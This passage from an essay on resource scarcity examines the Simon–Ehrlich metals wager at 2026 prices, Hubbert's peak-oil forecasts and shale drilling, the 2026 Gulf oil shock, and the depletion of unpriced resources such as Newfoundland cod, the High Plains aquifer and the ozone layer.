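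Kirchner thinks that the 1900 result mostly reflects China's growth in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine, and notes that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years. But a trend that holds only without these shocks is weak evidence, since one could just as well leave out the 1980s by calling the collapse of the tin council or China's cheap tungsten an accident.

The winner of a bet on a metal's price can depend on which product the bettors choose. According to the USGS figures, chromium ore cost 38% more in 2010 than in 1980 after inflation, but ferrochromium, the alloy steelmakers buy, cost 7% less, and pure chromium metal cost 51% less.

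Pooley and Tupy also publish the Simon Abundance Index, which covers 50 commodities and starts at 100 in 1980. It stood at about 618 in 2024. The index multiplies the gain in affordability by population growth. An hour's work bought about 3.4 times as much of the average commodity in 2024 as in 1980, when many commodities were expensive, and the world had about 1.8 times as many people. Because the index includes population growth, which does not measure scarcity, it would have risen by more than 80% even if commodity prices had not changed relative to wages.

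Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives Pooley and Tupy's figures through 2022. They measure the metals' abundance as the amount an hour's work buys, leaving out population. Abundance rose by 546% from 1900, while population rose by 400%. This measure is easier to interpret than one that includes population, but comparing the two percentages is little help in judging whether population growth caused the gain.

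### The commodity boom of the 2000s

Around 2000, Ehrlich's side of the bet looked hopeless. Copper was close to its lowest real price since the 1930s, and tin sold for less than half its 1980 price in dollars. Then China began building cities, factories and power lines on a huge scale. Its share of world copper demand rose from 12% in 2000 to nearly 40% in 2009 and 2010.

The average American copper price rose from 76 cents a pound in 2002 to $3.28 in 2007. Mining companies responded slowly. Between 2003 and 2007 they added capacity to produce 2.7 million tons of copper a year, but output rose by only 1.7 million, because mining companies everywhere needed equipment and skilled workers at the same time. The USGS says this limited how much extra copper miners could produce "at any price." Prices rose far above production costs, so depletion was not the main cause of the increase. By Christmas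 2008, during the financial crisis, copper had fallen to $1.25.

Nickel illustrates Simon's mechanism more clearly than any other metal in the original bet. Stainless steel mills needed more nickel than the mines could supply, and in May 2007 the average price reached $23.66 a pound, about eight times the 1980 average. High prices made it profitable for Chinese smelters to make nickel pig iron, a crude mixture of iron and nickel, from low-grade tropical ores that other companies had mostly ignored. They began in 2006 and later built plants in Indonesia, which now mines more than half of the world's nickel. In 2025 nickel averaged about $7 a pound, less than half the 2007 average even before adjusting for inflation. Producing the new supply has cleared a lot of forest and burned a great deal of coal, and the price does not reflect most of that environmental damage.

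Copper's real price also fell in the 2010s but stayed well above its 1990s level. Poorer ore and a shortage of large discoveries may be part of the reason, and nobody has yet found a copper equivalent of nickel pig iron.

### The records of 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 copper and tin reached record dollar prices in London. Copper, which had started 2025 below $9,000 a metric ton, passed $13,000 and briefly $14,500. Tin passed $50,000 and beat its record of 2022. The price of ammonium paratungstate, the chemical in which most tungsten changes hands, roughly tripled in a year, to about $1,000 per metric ton unit. (This unit is 10 kilograms of tungsten oxide.)

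If depletion were driving these prices, production costs should have risen about as fast, but copper's had not. By most industry estimates, nearly all mines could produce it for less than $7,000 a ton, around half the January price. World reserves still equaled 43 years of output, as in 1970. Several other causes explain the rise better.

In 2025, accidents hit three of the world's largest copper mines. Earth tremors flooded part of Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a tunnel collapse killed six workers at El Teniente in Chile, and a rush of wet mud killed seven at Grasberg in Indonesia. Depletion may have played a small part, because the companies at El Teniente and Grasberg have followed the ore deep underground, where such accidents are harder to prevent. The company at Grasberg did so after finishing the open pit.

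Traders expected the United States to tax imports of refined copper, so they shipped large amounts there beforehand. Stocks in American exchange warehouses rose from under 100,000 tons at the start of 2025 to around half a million a year later. That copper still existed, but buyers elsewhere couldn't easily get it.

War and local politics have disrupted tin and copper mining. Tin mining is concentrated in a few unstable places. The authorities in Wa State, a self-governing part of Myanmar, stopped most mining there in August 2023. In March 2025 the Bisie mine in Congo shut for several weeks as M23 rebels approached, and later that year Indonesia closed about a thousand illegal mines. Panama has kept a large copper mine closed since late 2023, after mass protests and a court ruling against the mine's contract.

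China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten. In February 2025 it began to require licences for exports of several tungsten products, and it also cut its first mining quota for the year. Shipments dropped while armies were buying more ammunition and factories still needed tungsten carbide for cutting tools. The low Chinese prices that helped Simon win had made this shortage worse. The USGS reports that by 1994 almost all the tungsten mines in market economies had stopped producing because prices were so low.

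**Data centres.** AI data centres use copper in power cables and cooling, and tin in the solder that holds chips to circuit boards. Their use of both metals is growing fast, but they took only around 4% of the world's copper in 2025. They probably affected the copper price more through investors' expectations for the 2030s than through the metal they had already used.

Suppliers had begun to respond by early 2026. The mining company Almonty was reopening Sangdong, a South Korean tungsten mine that had closed in the 1990s, and a new tungsten mine in Kazakhstan had started up in 2025. Recyclers already supplied about a third of the world's tungsten, mostly from worn-out cutting tools, and high prices gave workshops a reason to collect more scrap. The Bisie mine was producing again within weeks.

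The quickest responses for copper were recycling scrap and switching to aluminium. In January 2026 copper cost about four times as much as aluminium by weight, and an aluminium cable needs only about half the weight to carry the same current, so some makers of cables and air conditioners had a strong reason to switch. In December 2025 in Arizona, the mining company Rio Tinto produced its first copper from a process that uses bacteria to dissolve the metal from common sulphide ores, which ordinary acid leaching handles badly. If the process works at scale, it could do for those ores what leaching did for others in the 1980s. But large new copper mines take so long to open that any planned because of the 2026 price will add little supply before the late 2030s.

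### The wager at 2026 prices

The next table shows what each $200 stake from 1980 would have been worth later, in 1980 dollars. Ehrlich wins whenever the total is above $1,000. The figures use yearly average prices, so the 1990 total differs from the one in the actual bet. The last column instead uses rounded prices for January 2026.

| Metal | 1990 | 2000 | 2007 | 2010 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
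| Copper | 153 | 83 | 257 | 260 | 295 |
| Chromium metal | 108 | 74 | 86 | 98 | 80 |
| Nickel | 171 | 127 | 453 | 253 | 140 |
| Tin | 58 | 42 | 85 | 111 | 135 |
| Tungsten | 30 | 31 | 105 | 97 | 355 |
| Total | 520 | 357 | 986 | 819 | 1,005 |

At January 2026 prices, the bet would be a draw. Consumer prices had risen 3.95-fold since 1980, so copper had to cost more than about $8,800 a metric ton for Ehrlich to gain on it, and it cost about $13,000. Tin needed to reach nearly $74,000 and nickel nearly $26,000. Both were about a third below those prices, even though tin was at a record high. The chromium price is the least certain, since no exchange trades the metal, but an error of $3,000 a ton would change the total by only $20.

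The total depends heavily on tungsten. The 1980 price is for ore concentrate and the 2026 price is for the processed chemical, which usually costs more, so a stricter comparison would probably put Simon slightly ahead. But each further $100 increase in the tungsten price adds about $35 to the total, and at $2,000 per unit Ehrlich would win about $360 even if the prices of the other four metals stayed the same. The total also came close to $1,000 in 2007 because of nickel alone, whose price then fell by more than 40% in a year.

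The correction for inflation matters just as much. The price index for personal consumption expenditures, the US government's other main measure of inflation, has risen about 3.1-fold since 1980. With that index the total is about $1,280, and Ehrlich wins. The average hourly wage of American production workers rose about 4.7-fold, from $6.84 to around $32, so Simon wins if prices are measured relative to wages, with a total of about $850.

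Simon could also point to the wording of his original challenge, which covered only raw materials that governments did not control. He probably had cartels and price controls in mind, but tungsten is at least a similar case, since its main producer decides who may buy it abroad. The stakes in the other four metals were worth $650 in January 2026, compared with $800 at the start.

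## Peak oil: Hubbert's method and the shale boom

The best-known forecast of an oil peak came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who told an industry meeting in Texas in March 1956 that American oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Government geologists had been wrong about American oil for half a century, but Hubbert was right. Output peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades. His followers used the same method to forecast a peak in world output soon after 2000. That peak did not come, and since 2018 the United States has pumped more oil every year than it did in 1970.

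### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, treated the world's oil as a fixed supply because it took about 500 million years to form. Output from a fixed supply starts at zero and must end at zero, and the area under the production curve equals the total oil ever produced. Knowing that total and the output so far limits the shapes the rest of the curve can take.

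To estimate the total recoverable oil, Hubbert started with an oil-company geologist's estimate that American land would yield 110 billion barrels. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore oil, for a total of 150 billion. By the end of 1955 producers had pumped 52.5 billion of those barrels, half of them since 1939. The curve needed a long tail because old oilfields decline slowly. Since output was still rising, Hubbert found almost no way to avoid a peak around 1965. In case the estimate was too low, he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion equaled eight fields the size of East Texas, but it moved the peak only to about 1970.

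Hubbert drew these curves by hand. According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, he formally based them on an equation only in 1982. It was the logistic equation:

$$P = kQ\left(1-\frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

Here *P* is a year's output, *Q* is all the oil produced so far, *U* is all that will ever be produced, and *k* is a growth rate. Early on, *Q* is tiny compared with *U*, and output grows at about *k* a year. As *Q* approaches *U*, the bracket shrinks toward zero, and so does output. Output peaks when *Q* reaches half of *U*, which is ln(*U*/*Q* − 1)/*k* years away.

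Output in 1955 was 2.42 billion barrels. Putting that and the 52.5 billion into the equation gives a value of *k* for each total and peaks close to those Hubbert drew.

| Total, *U* (billion barrels) | *k* (% a year) | Peak | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.1 | late 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 6.3 | mid-1972 | 3.1 |

A third more oil delays the peak by less than eight years, much as extra coal did little for Jevons.

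Hubbert knew that companies recovered only about a third of the oil underground. He thought better methods would spread too slowly to change the date of the peak and would mainly slow the decline that followed. He was less gloomy about energy as a whole because he expected breeder reactors, which Nordhaus later used as his backstop technology, to become standard fairly soon.

### How the forecasts turned out

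American output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. Producers had by then pumped about 95 billion barrels, nearly half of Hubbert's larger total. The 1973 Arab oil embargo made Hubbert famous. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that world output could probably keep rising for only another six or eight years. Vincent McKelvey, the director of the USGS, had long defended much higher estimates of American oil than Hubbert's, and he resigned under pressure at the end of that year. Deming thinks McKelvey lost the job because of his optimism.

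The next table compares the two logistic curves with what happened.

| Year | Curve for 150 billion barrels | Curve for 200 billion barrels | Actual output (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 1990 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 2008 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

Hubbert's larger curve followed the decline fairly well into the 1990s, but it was already too low before shale oil mattered. By the end of 2008 Americans had pumped nearly 200 billion barrels, almost all of his larger total, and were still producing 1.8 billion a year. Roughly 16 billion of the barrels pumped by then came from Alaska, which his estimate had not covered.

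Hubbert's forecasts for American natural gas and world oil were much less accurate. He expected American gas output to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year. Output that year was about 22 trillion, and it is now nearly 40 trillion. He expected world oil output to peak around 2000 at two and a half times the 1956 rate, or roughly 14 billion barrels a year. The world produced about 25 billion barrels of crude in 2000, and annual output has grown since.

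### From *The End of Cheap Oil* to the price spike of 2008

In 1977, Hubbert forecast that world oil output would peak in 1995. Most people lost interest in the question when oil became cheap again in the late 1980s. *The End of Cheap Oil* (Campbell and Laherrère, 1998), published in *Scientific American*, revived that interest. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère had spent most of their careers exploring for oil. They forecast that output of conventional oil, the kind that flows readily into ordinary wells, would begin to decline before 2010.

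Campbell and Laherrère distrusted official estimates of oil reserves. Several members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, had sharply raised their reserve figures in the late 1980s without announcing large discoveries, when larger reserves could get a country a larger export quota. Campbell and Laherrère estimated that companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year in the 1990s, while the world used more than three times as much.

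Other experts were divided. Oil & Gas Journal's *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price* reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, expected a peak between 2010 and 2020. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expected output to keep growing. The Wilson Quarterly's *The End (of Cheap Oil) Is Near* mentioned at the time that the same issue of *Scientific American* also carried articles on ways to get more oil, including horizontal drilling.

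Oil cost about $13 a barrel in 1998 and about $65 by August 2005. That year Matthew Simmons, the head of a Houston investment bank, published *Twilight in the Desert*. He had reviewed about 200 technical papers by engineers who worked on Saudi oilfields and concluded that the largest fields were ageing and that the kingdom's reserves were much smaller than it claimed.

John Tierney, a *New York Times* columnist who had written the best-known account of the Simon–Ehrlich wager, called Simmons to propose another bet. *Economic Optimism?* (2010), the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's reprint of his column, gives the stake as $5,000. Simmons would win if oil averaged at least $200 a barrel over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Rita Simon, Julian Simon's widow, joined Tierney's side.

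For three years Simmons looked as if he might win. World crude output stayed at about 74 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2008 although the price more than doubled, as peak theorists had predicted. In July 2008 oil briefly passed $147 a barrel. Then the financial crisis cut demand, and by December the price was below $40. Even the July record was only about $130 in 2005 dollars.

Oil averaged just under $80 a barrel in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* calculated in late December that the price would have to reach $52,831 on New Year's Eve for Simmons to win. He had died that August. Simmons was right that oil would get more expensive, as the 2010 average was about 9% above the 2005 price after inflation, but his forecast was nearly three times the actual price.

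Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005) objected at the time of the bet that $5,000 was probably a small sum to Simmons, and that somebody who believed his forecast could have bet many millions of dollars on the oil market. Long-dated oil contracts were then trading far below $200, so investors with much more at stake did not share his view.

### Why the total keeps growing

Hubbert's equation treats *U*, the total that people will ever produce, as a constant, but that total depends on price and technique, much as a mineral reserve does. Hubbert had seen estimates change quickly. The geologist whose figures he used had put the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels around 1950, and by 1956 new discoveries had led Hubbert to raise it to 375 billion.

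Hubbert's paper also described a second peak, in Illinois. Drillers guided by surface rocks found the state's first fields from about 1905, and output then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began searching with seismographs, which map buried rock using sound waves, and by 1940 output was about four times the earlier peak. But Hubbert based his national forecast on a single peak, like Ohio's in 1896. Deming points out that Ohio later broke its record too, producing over 27 million barrels in 2019.

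The logistic equation can be tested without choosing a total in advance. Dividing it by *Q* gives

$$\frac{P}{Q} = k\left(1-\frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

so each year's output, as a share of all past output, should fall along a straight line as *Q* grows and reach zero when *Q* equals *U*. Hubbert's followers used this line to estimate *U*. In the United States the share fell from 3.7% in 1970 to 0.9% in 2008, and a line through those two points puts *U* at about 230 billion barrels. The country passed that total around 2020. By 2025 the share had doubled to 1.9%, although in the equation it can only fall.

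A bell-shaped production curve does not prove depletion. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe, who found that output of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal, followed an almost symmetrical curve because people stopped buying it, even though plenty is still in the ground.

### Horizontal drilling and fracking

Shale and similar rocks hold oil in pores so small and so poorly connected that it barely moves. To extract it, a company drills down two or three kilometres and gradually bends the well until it runs sideways through the oil-bearing layer, often for another three kilometres. In a layer 50 metres thick, a horizontal well can touch sixty times as much rock as a vertical one. Crews then use hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which they pump in water and sand at a pressure that cracks the rock, one stretch of the well at a time. The sand holds the cracks open so the oil can flow out.

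Companies had been fracturing ordinary wells since the late 1940s, and in 1957 Hubbert co-wrote a standard paper on which direction the cracks spread. Large-scale production from shale still took decades to develop.

After the gas shortages of the 1970s, the US Department of Energy funded studies of eastern shales, early horizontal wells in them, and ways to locate cracks from the tiny tremors they make. A research institute funded by a charge on pipeline gas paid for more of this work, and from 1980 Congress offered a tax credit for shale gas.

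George Mitchell, a Texas gas producer, had older fields that were running down, so in 1981 his company began drilling the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth. It persisted even though it earned little there for most of the next 17 years. In 1997 one of his engineers, Nick Steinsberger, tried replacing the expensive gel in the fracturing fluid with plain water and a few additives, which cost less and soon gave better wells. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and combined the method with horizontal drilling.

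Gas was cheap for most of the 1990s, so high prices are a poor explanation for Mitchell's breakthrough, though the tax credit and a favourable long-term sales contract kept him going. High prices explain much better why his methods spread so quickly. Gas became far more expensive after 2000, and between 2011 and 2014 oil at around $100 a barrel paid for thousands of wells in North Dakota and Texas. Expensive energy did more to spread the invention than to bring it about, which is a weaker effect than the theory of induced innovation describes.

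American oil output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to a record 13.7 million in 2025. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027. According to WordDisk's *Jean Laherrere*, Laherrère had expected American natural gas output to fall to about 12 trillion cubic feet by 2020, but it was 28.8 trillion in 2017.

### The best case for the peak-oil school

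Campbell and Laherrère's forecast covered conventional oil, and it was close. WordDisk quotes a 2019 German government study that found conventional crude output had stagnated since 2005, and in 2010 the IEA dated the peak to 2006. Campbell and Laherrère had forecast a decline rather than a plateau, but nearly all the growth in oil output since the mid-2000s has come from shale, Canadian tar sands and the liquids that come up with natural gas.

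They were also partly right about price. Oil mostly cost less than $30 a barrel between 1986 and 2003, and mostly more than $50 since 2005. After inflation, the average price has more than doubled. Shale oil costs too much to produce to bring the old prices back. Oil executives surveyed in March 2026 said they needed $63 to $69 a barrel to break even in the main Texas basins.

Shale output is also hard to sustain. A typical well's output falls by well over half in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. The IEA estimated in 2025 that shale oil output would fall by more than 35% within a year if investment stopped. Companies have kept drilling so far, but they began with their best locations, and costs will rise if better techniques stop making up for poorer rock.

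Discoveries are still far below consumption. In recent years companies have found around 5 or 6 billion barrels of oil equivalent a year, including gas, while the world pumps about 30 billion barrels of crude. This gap is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks because, as with copper, most additions to reserves come from known fields and known shale rather than new discoveries. World proved reserves have grown from about 1 trillion barrels in 1998 to about 1.7 trillion. But much of the increase is heavy oil in Venezuela and Canada, which is expensive to produce.

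Hubbert's curve has worked best in small, well-explored regions where no new technique has come along. British output in the North Sea peaked in 1999 and has since fallen by more than three-quarters, despite several periods of high prices.

### The Gulf war of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 caused a real oil shortage. Before the war, about 20% of world supplies, or some 20 million barrels a day, passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf (MarineLink, *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast*, 2026). Between April and June the flow averaged 4.9 million (Fitzgerald, *Oil disruptions from Iran war to continue through next year, US says*, 2026). Gulf producers could not export their oil or store much of it, so they shut down wells. The EIA estimated that this cut output by 10.9 million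 barrels a day in May, around a tenth of the world's supply.

Traffic began to recover in early summer, but then Iran attacked tankers again and the United States renewed its blockade of Iranian oil. In September, attackers hit the Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait by carrying oil to the Red Sea.

| Period | Average price of Brent, the main world benchmark ($ a barrel) | Gulf output held back (million barrels a day) |
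|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 69 | none |
| August 2026 | 91 | 5.8 |
| September 2026 | 114 | 4.8 |
| October 2026 | 124 | not yet estimated in the October outlook |

Anadolu Agency's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti* gives the October price and reports that it was the highest since July 2022, adjusted for inflation. Prices kept rising after the worst output losses because buyers had been using up their stocks, and diesel was especially scarce. American diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon in September.

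The price of oil quadrupled after the 1973 embargo took roughly 4 to 5 million barrels a day off the market. This time it did not quite double, although the Gulf was holding back more than twice as much oil in May. Emergency stocks, pipelines that avoid the strait and economies that use less oil per dollar of output probably all helped limit the increase.

Shale companies responded, but slowly. American crude averaged $84 a barrel through August, well above the price new Texas wells need to be profitable. Yet output in the first half of the year was only 2% higher than a year earlier, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). The increase forecast for 2027 would bring output to 0.6 million barrels a day above its 2025 level, a small fraction of the output the Gulf lost.

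The oil is still under the Gulf, so none of this was depletion. But Campbell and Laherrère had also warned in 1998 that the world would come to depend on Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those five countries produced about 24 million barrels a day in February 2026, nearly 30% of the world's crude. Their share was about the same in 1998, so dependence did not grow as they expected, but it was large enough to do great damage. Simmons's worry about Saudi Arabia looks less well founded, since the country was producing 10.5 million barrels a day before the war, more than when his book came out.

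### Peak demand

Many analysts now expect oil demand to peak before supply has to, mainly because drivers are switching to electric cars, which made up about a quarter of new cars sold in 2025. The main scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook had demand peaking at 102 million barrels a day in 2030, according to the energy news site Gas Outlook. The outlook also brought back a scenario in which governments add no new policies and demand reaches 113 million barrels a day in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). A year earlier, all the agency's scenarios had shown a peak before 2030.

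The IEA published its newest outlook in November 2026. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the main scenarios changed little despite the war. The agency added a case in which countries respond more strongly to the war and oil and gas decline faster. Its director, Fatih Birol, told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" the switch to electricity. But the crisis reduces fossil fuel demand only slightly in four of the five futures the agency considered, according to Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*.

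OPEC forecasts no peak in oil demand. Its 2026 outlook has demand growing from 105.1 million barrels a day in 2025 to 113.3 million in 2030 (MarineLink, *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years*, 2026) and 124.1 million in 2050 (Novruz, *OPEC*, 2026). The 2030 figure is 11 million above the IEA's main scenario of 2025, a gap larger than Saudi Arabia's pre-war output. Part of the gap exists because OPEC counts biofuels. Its members also depend on oil income and have reason to want investors to believe in growth.

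The two sides disagree even about current demand. *EIA says global oil demand to fall by 1M barrels a day* (Anchondo and Bikales, 2026) reports that in June the EIA expected world demand to fall by 1 million barrels a day in 2026. In October OPEC still expected a rise of 0.2 million, followed by 2.6 million in 2027, according to *Global oil demand to see slower growth in 2026* (Xinhua, 2026). OPEC expects part of the 2027 increase to come from countries refilling their stocks, so strong growth that year would not show that OPEC is right about the 2030s.

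If the IEA's main scenario is right, world oil output will rise and fall roughly along Hubbert's curve, and a great deal of oil will stay in the ground, as most of Britain's coal did.

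## Resources without a price, where the pessimists did better

Pessimists have a better record on resources without a price than on metals or food. Oil, coal and copper have owners, who lose money if they sell too cheaply. Nobody owns the ozone layer or the fish in the open sea, and in many places nobody owns the water under a farm until somebody pumps it out. When such a resource becomes scarce, no price rises, so nobody earns more by saving it or finding a substitute. In 1992 Nordhaus gave the example of the lower Rhine, where Dutch swimmers didn't pay for clean water and factories upstream dumped untreated waste in the river for free.

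### Why higher prices can make things worse

In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained why fishing fleets overfish. A captain who leaves a fish in the sea to grow has no claim on it later, because another boat may catch it. Boats therefore keep joining the fishery as long as a trip pays. Suppose a day's fishing costs *c*, a ton of fish sells for *p*, and a boat catches a fraction *q* of the stock each day. Boats stop joining when the stock has fallen to

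$$N = \frac{c}{pq}$$

because the average day at sea then only just covers its cost. A higher price lowers this number, and so does better sonar. When copper becomes expensive, companies look for more ore, but expensive cod attracts more boats to the fish that are left.

An owner who could keep other boats out would fish less. In the table, the fish stock grows along the logistic curve Hubbert used for oil, and the owner ignores interest. Stocks are percentages of the unfished level, and yearly catches are percentages of the largest sustainable catch.

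| Price of fish | Stock, open to all | Catch, open to all | Stock, one owner | Catch, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 60 | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| Twice as high | 30 | 84 | 65 | 91 |
| Four times as high | 15 | 51 | 58 | 98 |

Owning a resource does not always prevent its depletion. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner facing a high interest rate may make the most money by wiping out a slow-breeding species, such as a whale, and investing the proceeds.

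### Newfoundland cod

The cod off eastern Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. Catches peaked at 810,000 tons in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), and foreign factory trawlers took most of that. In 1977 Canada extended its waters to 200 nautical miles and took control of the catch, so by the 1980s the fishery was no longer open to everyone.

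But the Canadian limits were too high. Scientists judged the stock partly by how much trawlers caught per day, which stayed high because cod crowd together and crews could find the remaining shoals with sonar. When the scientists realised their mistake, they advised a limit of 125,000 tons for 1989. The government set 235,000, largely to protect jobs.

The spawning stock then collapsed, and in 1992 the government closed the commercial fishery. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, the largest layoff in Canadian history, according to Forward (2026) in *In cod we trust*. Most people expected the closure to last a few years, but it lasted until 2024, with limited inshore fishing in most years.

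Fisheries and Oceans Canada blames the cod collapse on extremely cold water as well as overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, also collapsed in 1991. The department estimates that causes other than fishing killed more than 90% of adult cod each year around 1992–94. Some biologists think that many of these deaths were really unreported catch.

In a comment printed with Nordhaus's 1992 paper, Robert Stavins said he thought minerals were hard to exhaust because their prices reflect scarcity, while "renewable" resources such as fish were easier to exhaust because their prices often don't. Below a critical size, he explained, an animal population shrinks even if nobody hunts it, because too few animals find mates to make up for losses to predators and disease. Hunters did not shoot every passenger pigeon, but the species still died out. His other example, the blue whale, has done better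 than he feared. Its numbers around Antarctica have been growing since the 1970s, though they are still a small fraction of what they were.

Cod has partly recovered too. Its spawning stock grew from 338,000 tons in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and in June the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that it was in the "healthy zone". The new limit is 59,000 tons, compared with 266,000 in 1988. *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), a response to the assessment by the campaign group Oceana Canada, says that the new label comes mostly from changed benchmarks. The official scientists partly agree that the revised benchmarks make the stock look healthier, but they also estimate that it grew by 60% in two years.

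Other Canadian cod stocks are doing badly. The stock off Newfoundland's south coast is at its lowest level on record (Fagan, 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*). The northern Gulf of St. Lawrence stock was at 30% of its critical limit in 2025 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026).

People elsewhere could buy other white fish, and Newfoundland's boats turned to snow crab, which probably did well partly because there were fewer cod to eat it. In 2025 the province sold $708 million of crab and $62 million of northern cod. This looks like the kind of substitution Simon expected, but many people who lost their jobs did not benefit. Forward reports that the fish plant in Port Union had about 1,000 workers before the closure and 200 when it reopened to process shrimp.

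### The High Plains aquifer

The High Plains aquifer lies under eight American states, from South Dakota to Texas, and supplies about 30% of the groundwater that American farmers use for irrigation. Farmers pay for the well, the pump and the energy, but usually nothing for the water. In Texas, landowners can generally pump as much as they like, even if this lowers the water level in a neighbour's well.

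The US Geological Survey estimates that the High Plains aquifer lost about 286 million acre-feet (350 cubic kilometres) of water between about 1950 and 2019. That is only about 9% of the original amount, but water levels fell by more than 40 feet in Texas while hardly changing in Nebraska, where rain refills the aquifer faster. In 2013 David Steward and colleagues at Kansas State University estimated that farmers had pumped out 30% of the water under western Kansas and would take another 39% within 50 years if they carried on as before. Rain was replacing only about 15% of what they pumped.

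Forecasts of groundwater depletion resemble the old exhaustion forecasts, but new discoveries are much less likely to upset them because geologists already know roughly where the water is. Falling water tables do not prove that farmers are wasting water, though. In 1980 the economists Micha Gisser and David Sánchez calculated that, for a large aquifer in New Mexico, the best possible controls on pumping would earn farmers hardly more than unrestricted pumping. Later studies found larger gains in some other places, and the calculation leaves out the rivers that dry up when the water table falls.

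Better technology did not solve the problem by itself. Kansas subsidised more efficient sprinklers, but the economists Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin found that farmers who installed them pumped more water, partly because they switched to crops that need more of it. Jevons described the same rebound for coal, and in Kansas it was large enough to cancel the saving.

A limit on pumping worked better in part of Sheridan County, in northwestern Kansas, where farmers agreed to pump about 20% less over five years, starting in 2013. The actual cut was between a quarter and a third, according to studies. Irrigators there also earned slightly more than their neighbours outside the area, because they saved more on pumping, seed and fertiliser than they lost from lower yields. The area covers only about 100 square miles, but it had the same water and crop prices as the farms around it.

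### Quotas and permits

The Alaskan halibut fishery had a catch limit long before it had quotas for individual boats. Managers enforced the limit by shortening the season, which by the early 1990s lasted two or three days a year in the main areas. Boats raced each other in any weather, and most of the catch ended up in freezers. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a share of the catch limit, which the owner could sell or fish at any time during the season. The season grew to about eight months, and fishermen got better prices for fresh fish.

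Individual shares also seem to protect fish. In 2008 Christopher Costello and colleagues compared about 11,000 fisheries and found that those with tradable shares were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. Better-managed countries may have been more likely to adopt shares, which would exaggerate the effect. Shares don't help if the total catch allowed is too high. The companies that trawled for northern cod had held fixed shares of the catch since the early 1980s, and the stock still collapsed.

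Nordhaus saw a hopeful sign in another scheme that was new in 1992, an American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. American power stations now emit less than a tenth as much sulphur dioxide as they did in 1990, and permits cost much less than most forecasters expected. Cheap low-sulphur coal, later regulations and the switch to gas account for part of the fall in emissions.

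### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The chemical company DuPont looked for substitutes but stopped around 1980, because the substitutes would cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to buy them.

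British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1998. DuPont had by then resumed its research on substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty several times, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Electronics companies, which had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, found that they could use water or skip the cleaning, and often saved money. The economist Eugénie Dugoua later found that patents and scientific papers on substitutes rose sharply after 1987. The response resembles induced innovation, but a regulation, rather than a rising price, prompted it.

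World production of CFCs and similar chemicals has fallen by about 99%. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. This is perhaps the clearest case since Malthus of a scientific warning that helped prevent the harm it described. The Montreal Protocol cites the danger to ozone as its reason, and the industry had shelved its work on substitutes when it expected no regulation.

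The Montreal Protocol had some advantages that a treaty on carbon dioxide lacks. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the replacements, and rich countries agreed to pay poor countries' costs of switching. One group of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

### The counter-bet of 1995

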